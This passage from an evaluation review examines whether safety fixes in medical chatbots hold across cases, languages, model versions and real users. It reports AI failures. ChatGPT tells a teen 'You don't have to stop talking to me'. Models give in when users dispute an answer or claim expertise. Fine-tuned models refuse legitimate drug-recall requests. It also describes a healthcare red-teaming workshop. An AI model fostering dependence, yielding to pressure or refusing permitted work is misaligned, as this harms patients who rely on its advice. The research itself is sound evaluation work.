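Other safeguards did better. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and that its answers in crises were generally shorter and more substantive. But when a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, the reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me." The October 2025 model had scored 97% on OpenAI's emotional reliance test. One reply from a later product doesn't invalidate that score, but it is close to the behavior OpenAI meant its taxonomy to prevent.

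OpenAI told NPR that it had serious concerns about the institute's methods, especially its test of parental alerts, because the link between a teenager's account and a parent's takes several hours to activate. If the testers began before the link was active, the missing alerts may reflect that delay rather than a failure to detect distress. Repeating the test on accounts linked at least a day earlier would show whether the delay was the cause.

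## Whether fixes hold for new cases, new settings and real users

Suppose the team has released its asthma fix and the stored message passes every regression test. The next person to have an attack will describe it differently, perhaps in another language, and may be using a later version of the model. Each of these differences takes the case further from the training data:

| What changes | Example | What a good result would show |
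|---|---|---|
| The wording | The same man mentions his inhaler last, or adds that his wife thinks he is fine | The model has not just memorised the message |
| The case | A teenager has a severe attack at school | The model has learned something about severe asthma |
| The type of failure or the subject | A woman with diabetes develops ketoacidosis | The model has learned to act on danger signs more generally |
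| The language or population | A woman in Nairobi describes her attack in Swahili | The fix does not depend on English phrases or British services |
| The model version | The team runs the same cases on next year's model | The fix has survived training for other purposes |
| The user | A real person describes an attack and decides what to do | People can get the right advice from the model and act on it |

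A fix that passes a test low in the table still needs the tests above it. For example, it may work on a new subject but fail when the user argues back.

Most of the best-known clinical studies test finished products whose training is undisclosed. These studies can show how safe a product is, but without a documented change to test, they can't show whether any particular fix made it safer.

### Sixty new cases for ChatGPT Health

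Ramaswamy and colleagues varied both the case and the wording when they tested ChatGPT Health. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in one version with symptoms only and another that added findings such as lab results. They gave ChatGPT Health each of these 60 cases in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, and some of which added a barrier to care or another person's opinion of the symptoms. The team collected all 960 answers between 9 and 11 January 2026, within days of the product's launch.

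Three physicians on the team independently decided how urgent each case was and agreed closely. Half the cases had a single correct answer:

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | 65% | – |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | – | 52% |

ChatGPT Health did much better between these extremes. Its answers were right 93% of the time when the patient needed a doctor within weeks, and 77% of the time when the patient needed one within 24 to 48 hours.

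The headline under-triage rate of 52% (33 of 64 answers) comes from only two patients, one with asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 answers (88%) and the other patient in 5 of 32 (16%), so the combined rate describes neither condition well. The rate would have been 17% if the researchers had also counted the 128 answers about textbook emergencies, none of which under-triaged the patient. The study therefore shows that the product consistently under-triaged one kind of asthma attack, by the researchers' standard, but not that it misses half of all emergencies.

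Press reports disagree about over-triage. Medical Brief quotes an outside researcher as saying the product told 64.8% of safe individuals to seek immediate care. In the paper, that figure covers any advice more urgent than staying at home. Most of these answers recommended a scheduled appointment, and none sent the patient to an emergency department, as Healthcare Brew (2026) reports.

In cases where the patient could safely stay home, over-triage occurred in 95% of answers based on symptoms alone, compared with 34% of those that also drew on test results. Since few people at home have lab results, the higher figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would experience.

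### Relatives' reassurance and crisis banners

Some variants added a remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. In the borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 answers with such a remark and 8 of 240 without one. In the clear cases, the remarks had no significant effect.

ChatGPT Health shifted the urgency of the care it recommended 13.3% of the time when the message included a friend's remark, compared with 3.3% without one. Medical Brief reports that it was nearly 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms after a friend's reassurance, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 11.7, which adjusts for differences between cases and counts shifts in either direction. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, perhaps because some of the remarks were false alarms. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark,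 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. This study doesn't show that such a remark turns a clear emergency into a routine appointment, but a team should still test its asthma fix with a reassuring relative in the message.

The crisis banner was much more sensitive to irrelevant details. In one scenario, a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 variants when he gave only his symptoms, but in none when he added normal test results, even though those results did not lower his risk.

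Across seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each written with and without findings, the banner appeared in 4 of the 14 cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues call the pattern inverted because the banner appeared less reliably for patients at higher risk. It appeared in one of the six cases where the patient had identified a method and in three of the other eight. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance. The results are much stronger evidence that the banner was unreliable than that it was least reliable at the highest risk.

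### OpenAI's reply and a change of format

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Medical Economics reported a fuller reply, in which OpenAI said it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions and that only a limited number of users had access while it worked on safety. Such limited access is hard to reconcile with the 40 million daily users in Mount Sinai's account, unless that number counts everyone who asks ChatGPT about health. OpenAI also told Medical Brief that it continuously updates the model, so the results may no longer describe the current product.

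Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested part of OpenAI's objection. They gave the basic version of all 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and changed the wording and the answer format separately. A physician checked that the rewritten messages kept the original facts and urgency. The table shows the results for the four emergency cases:

| Wording | Answer format | Under-triage |
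|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style | One letter only | 21% |

All the free-text answers that counted as under-triage were placed in the 24-to-48-hour category, but most of them advised the patient to see someone the same day. For ketoacidosis without lab results, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The LLM judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions. When the models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs.

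Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the headline rate depends heavily on the measurement. They also acknowledge that each format produced a separate answer, so their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. Sixty percent of all the free-text answers made urgent care depend on information the model didn't have. A conditional plan is safe only if the patient can follow it, and someone with ketoacidosis may be too ill to test themselves and interpret the result. The natural next experiment is a conversation with scripted patient replies, so that the model can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice.

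Changing the prompt format did not fix the models' answers to the asthma case that omitted test results. The six models recommended emergency care in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt, and less often in every other format. So the problem was not limited to ChatGPT Health or to lettered answers.

But the answer may not have been a failure. The patient had used his reliever four times and could still speak in full sentences, and the physician who audited the answers did not agree that he clearly needed the emergency department. Under the British guidance used in the constructed example, he would not yet have reached ten puffs, though he should call if he got worse at any point. A developer who labelled this answer as a missed emergency and trained on it might teach the model to over-triage. More clinicians should review the label before anyone tries to fix the model.

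### Later models on other emergencies

A proper retest would give the same 960 prompts to a later version of ChatGPT Health. Tests of later general-purpose models with different questions are a weaker substitute. On respiratory questions, Xiao and colleagues found under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. These rates are far below 52%, but the cases were different, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI has fixed the asthma problem.

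The choice of cases also limits what a perfect score can show. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small British comparison, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergencies, including stroke and sepsis, to the emergency department. The NHS 111 online symptom checker sent four and recommended a call with a nurse for the fifth, a dangerous rise in eye pressure. ChatGPT Health had also done well on textbook emergencies, so this result gives little information about attacks that become dangerous gradually.

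### From drug names to singers and places

One experiment tested a known fix on new topics. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied requests that contradict themselves. The researchers asked models to write a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. The two names refer to the same medicine, so the letter would be false. Earlier work had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly.

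The models wrote the letter even though they could identify the names. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. When the prompt allowed refusal and included a reminder to recall how the two names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of 50 requests and gave the right reason. Llama3-8B also refused much more often, but mostly without explaining what was wrong.

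Chen and colleagues then used these better-prompted answers as training data. Three GPT models answered requests about 50 drugs, both from brand to generic and from generic to brand, producing 300 examples. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples taught GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B to refuse without the extra instructions. Llama's training took less than an hour and would cost under $10 in rented computing time. No clinician wrote the example answers, so this experiment tests how well a fix transfers, not how useful clinicians' corrections are.

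The researchers tested the models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused before training | 12% | 30% |
| Refused after training | 100% | 99% |
| Refused after training and gave the right reason | 79% | 70% |

The reported improvements were similar for requests about singers, writers and places, where two names again referred to the same thing, so the models had learned more than a list of drugs.

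These tests varied the subject, but every request made the same mistake of treating two names for one thing as if they were different things. Nobody tested whether the models would also resist a new type of error, such as a false claim about a dose or a diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues' test of whether fine-tuning made the models less helpful is less reassuring than they suggest. They wrote 20 reasonable requests, including ten about real drug safety recalls, and judged the answers themselves. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and the fine-tuned Llama3-8B with 12, fewer than the original models did. Chen and colleagues call this a successful balance because the models explained their refusals and their scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed, but a model that declines to write about a genuine recall could leave patients taking an unsafe drug. With only 20 requests, Llama3-8B's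 true compliance rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

The tests also ended after one message, so the user could not dispute the answer. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reactions to false medical claims under 48 conditions. The models gave in nearly three times as often when the user disputed their earlier answer as when the false claim was in the first message. They also gave in more often when the prompt presented the user as a physician or medical student. A fix for this kind of failure should therefore have to hold through at least one round of disagreement, including with a user who claims expertise.

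### Other languages, countries and patients

A fix that works in English may depend on English phrases. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model entirely in Japanese with 30 symptom descriptions and 60 invented people, who differed in age, region, health literacy and access to care. The model continued to under-triage cases with red flags even when the researchers reduced the randomness in its answers. The test had no English version, so the result doesn't show whether using Japanese caused the under-triage.

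JMedEthicBench showed for six medical models that English isn't always the safer language, so a developer has to test each language directly. Ideally, clinicians who speak the language would write new messages, because a translated English message may not sound like a local patient.

The right advice can also depend on the country. In the British study by Bean and colleagues, a model recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. Either recommendation might earn points under a rubric that rewards telling the patient to call an ambulance. The asthma fix would need a separate criterion for giving a number that works where the patient is.

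Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of patients' race or sex on ChatGPT Health's answers. The product under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of answers and white patients in 14.3%, but the true rate for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients. That range is too wide to conclude that the product treats both groups equally. The cases also only stated the patient's race, whereas real groups of patients may differ in how they describe symptoms and what care they can get.

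### Rerunning old failures

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple test of whether failures last. At a workshop in August 2024, 46 participants, 18 of them with clinical backgrounds, spent about two hours writing realistic prompts for four models. They were looking for answers that could harm a patient, not trying to trick the models. One participant uploaded the same spinal X-ray twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement.

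The participants found 32 prompts that produced a failure, some of them on more than one model. Two to four months later, the organisers ran the prompts again:

| Model | Failures that recurred on the same model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 of 17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8 of 9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 of 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 of 6 |

Altogether, 27 of 37 failures recurred. Balazadeh and colleagues report no attempt to fix any of them in between, so the ten that did not recur are not evidence that fixes work.

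Ordinary variation between answers seems a likelier explanation than model updates for why those ten failures disappeared. OpenAI and Google can update GPT-4o and Gemini at any time, while the weights of Llama and Mistral stay the same unless the user installs another version. If updates had removed the failures, a larger share should have disappeared on GPT-4o and Gemini, but 6 of 26 disappeared on those models, compared with 4 of 11 on Llama and Mistral. The numbers are small, and the comparison assumes that the organisers reran the same versions of Llama and Mistral. This variation is another reason to rerun each stored failure many times after a fix.

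Failures found in one model can also recur in others. Llama 3 8B, for which the participants had reported no failures, repeated 17 of the 26 that the organisers tried on it. GPT-4o repeated only 4 of the 14 found on other models. A collection of failures from one model is a useful starting point for testing another, but it can't show how the two compare overall, since the participants used ChatGPT most. In four cases, Gemini avoided a failure first seen in GPT-4o by declining to answer, which may be safe but should count as a refusal, not a correct answer.

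Some later models also did slightly worse after deliberate safety work, including GPT-5.1 Instant on mental health and Anthropic's June 2026 models on self-harm. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published enough about the training to show whether later changes undid an earlier fix or the new models never fully had it.

### 810 conversations with simulated users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares several generations of chatbots using a framework called SIM-VAIL. It has 30 kinds of simulated user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or becoming dependent on the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and tried to provoke unsafe replies. Nine chatbots each had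 three conversations with every kind of user, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

An LLM judge scored concerning behavior from 1 to 10 (higher is worse). Each company's newer models generally scored lower than its older ones, except that xAI's newer Grok 4 had the worst score of all. Transluce's evaluation also found newer models generally safer, but neither study can show that a particular fix caused the improvement.

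The results are more useful for showing where safety fails to carry over. Scores were worst for simulated users with psychosis or mania and best for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The Grok models behaved much like the others with the OCD users but were far more dangerous with those who had mania. A developer who tested only simulated users with OCD would have missed this difference. Concerning behavior also increased as conversations went on.

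In one experiment, the researchers found the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 on the ten-point scale, replaced it with a safer one, and continued the conversation from both versions. The chatbot's later replies were safer after the replacement, by about 0.4 points on average, and the difference lasted for the five turns they followed. This supports catching a dangerous reply early, for example with a classifier that triggers a rewrite. But the average benefit was small, and the experiment used replies that the judge had already identified, some of which a real classifier would miss.

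Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the judge agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement was fairly weak in both cases. The correlation was 0.49 between a clinician and the judge, and 0.41 between two clinicians. The clinicians' intraclass correlation was 0.31, close to the overall 0.269 for the three psychiatrists who rated 360 replies.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) score, 1.02, but it had also played the users, and another Claude model had judged the conversations. When GPT-5 played the users and judged the conversations instead, Sonnet's score rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that this rules out favouritism, because 1.9 is still better than the 3.02 that GPT-5 received in the original audit. But the two scores come from audits with different users and judges. A fair check would have put GPT-5 and the other chatbots through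 the second audit too.

The clinicians rated the realism of the simulated exchanges 4.15 out of 5 on average, but a simulated user can sound like a patient without behaving like one over a whole conversation. The researchers also accessed the chatbots through their APIs, without the safeguards in consumer apps. A developer could tune a model to the 30 published profiles, although simulated users adapt as the conversation develops, which makes them harder to memorise than the fixed prompts that *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* warns about.

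### People who asked the models themselves

Bean and colleagues tested how people use a model's answers to make medical decisions. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants had to name the conditions they were considering and choose what to do.

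| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using a model, but the two groups were about equally likely to choose the right action. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

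The transcripts show that information was lost both when participants described their symptoms and when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of their conversations with participants, partly because people left things out. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and participants had to pick the right one even though only about a third of the suggestions were correct. Participants left roughly half or more of the correct suggestions out of their final answers.

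This limits what a better model can achieve by itself. If a fix raised the share of conversations with a correct suggestion from 70% to 80%, but people still used only half of those suggestions, their success rate would rise only from 35% to 40%. Teaching the model to ask about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned, or to give one clear instruction instead of several possibilities, might help more than improving its medical knowledge. The study didn't test either change.

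Easier tests did not predict these results. The models usually passed exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases exam scores above 80% corresponded to user success rates below 20%. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with simulated users, who did better than the real users and varied less, and whose results were only weakly related to those of the real users. This is a reason for caution about every evaluation that relies on simulated patients, although SIM-VAIL measured dangerous replies rather than whether users reached the right decision.

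All three models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions or infer more from an incomplete message. The participants were healthy volunteers acting out a scenario. Someone struggling to breathe may describe the attack better because they are feeling it, or worse because they are frightened.

Records from real services don't depend on participants acting as patients. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker, between January and August 2025. Users sought advice for themselves and could choose between a structured questionnaire and a conversation with a language model. Because they chose the interface, any difference between the two groups may reflect who preferred each one. The service also recorded what users intended to do next, but not what they did.

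### What researchers have tested after a known fix

Documented fixes have mostly been tested on cases similar to their training data. ClinAlign's rubric training improved answers to HealthBench questions that were not in its training set, and fine-tuning on 900 refusals worked on 900 new requests. Chen and colleagues also tested requests about a different subject, but with the same logical mistake. There is less evidence for other populations. The 29 general criteria in Health-SCORE also improved results on a Chinese benchmark, but that test differed in more than its setting.

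Almost all the evidence on later versions and real users comes from finished products. The companies that train the models rarely publish a before-and-after test of a single change, and researchers who study real users have had to use the models as released. The Penda Health trial measured patient outcomes after adding a documented tool, but the tool advised clinicians and did not involve retraining a model. None of these studies compared a group given a model with a clinical fix to a group given the same model without it.

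Such a trial would be feasible with volunteers. Researchers could use Bean and colleagues' design, randomly assign people to the model before or after the asthma fix, and include both the emergency and the matching case where the inhaler worked. If 44% of people chose the right action with the old version, about 1,100 responses per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. That is less than twice the 600 per group that Bean and colleagues collected. The trial would show whether the fix changes what people decide to do, but not whether fewer patients come to harm.
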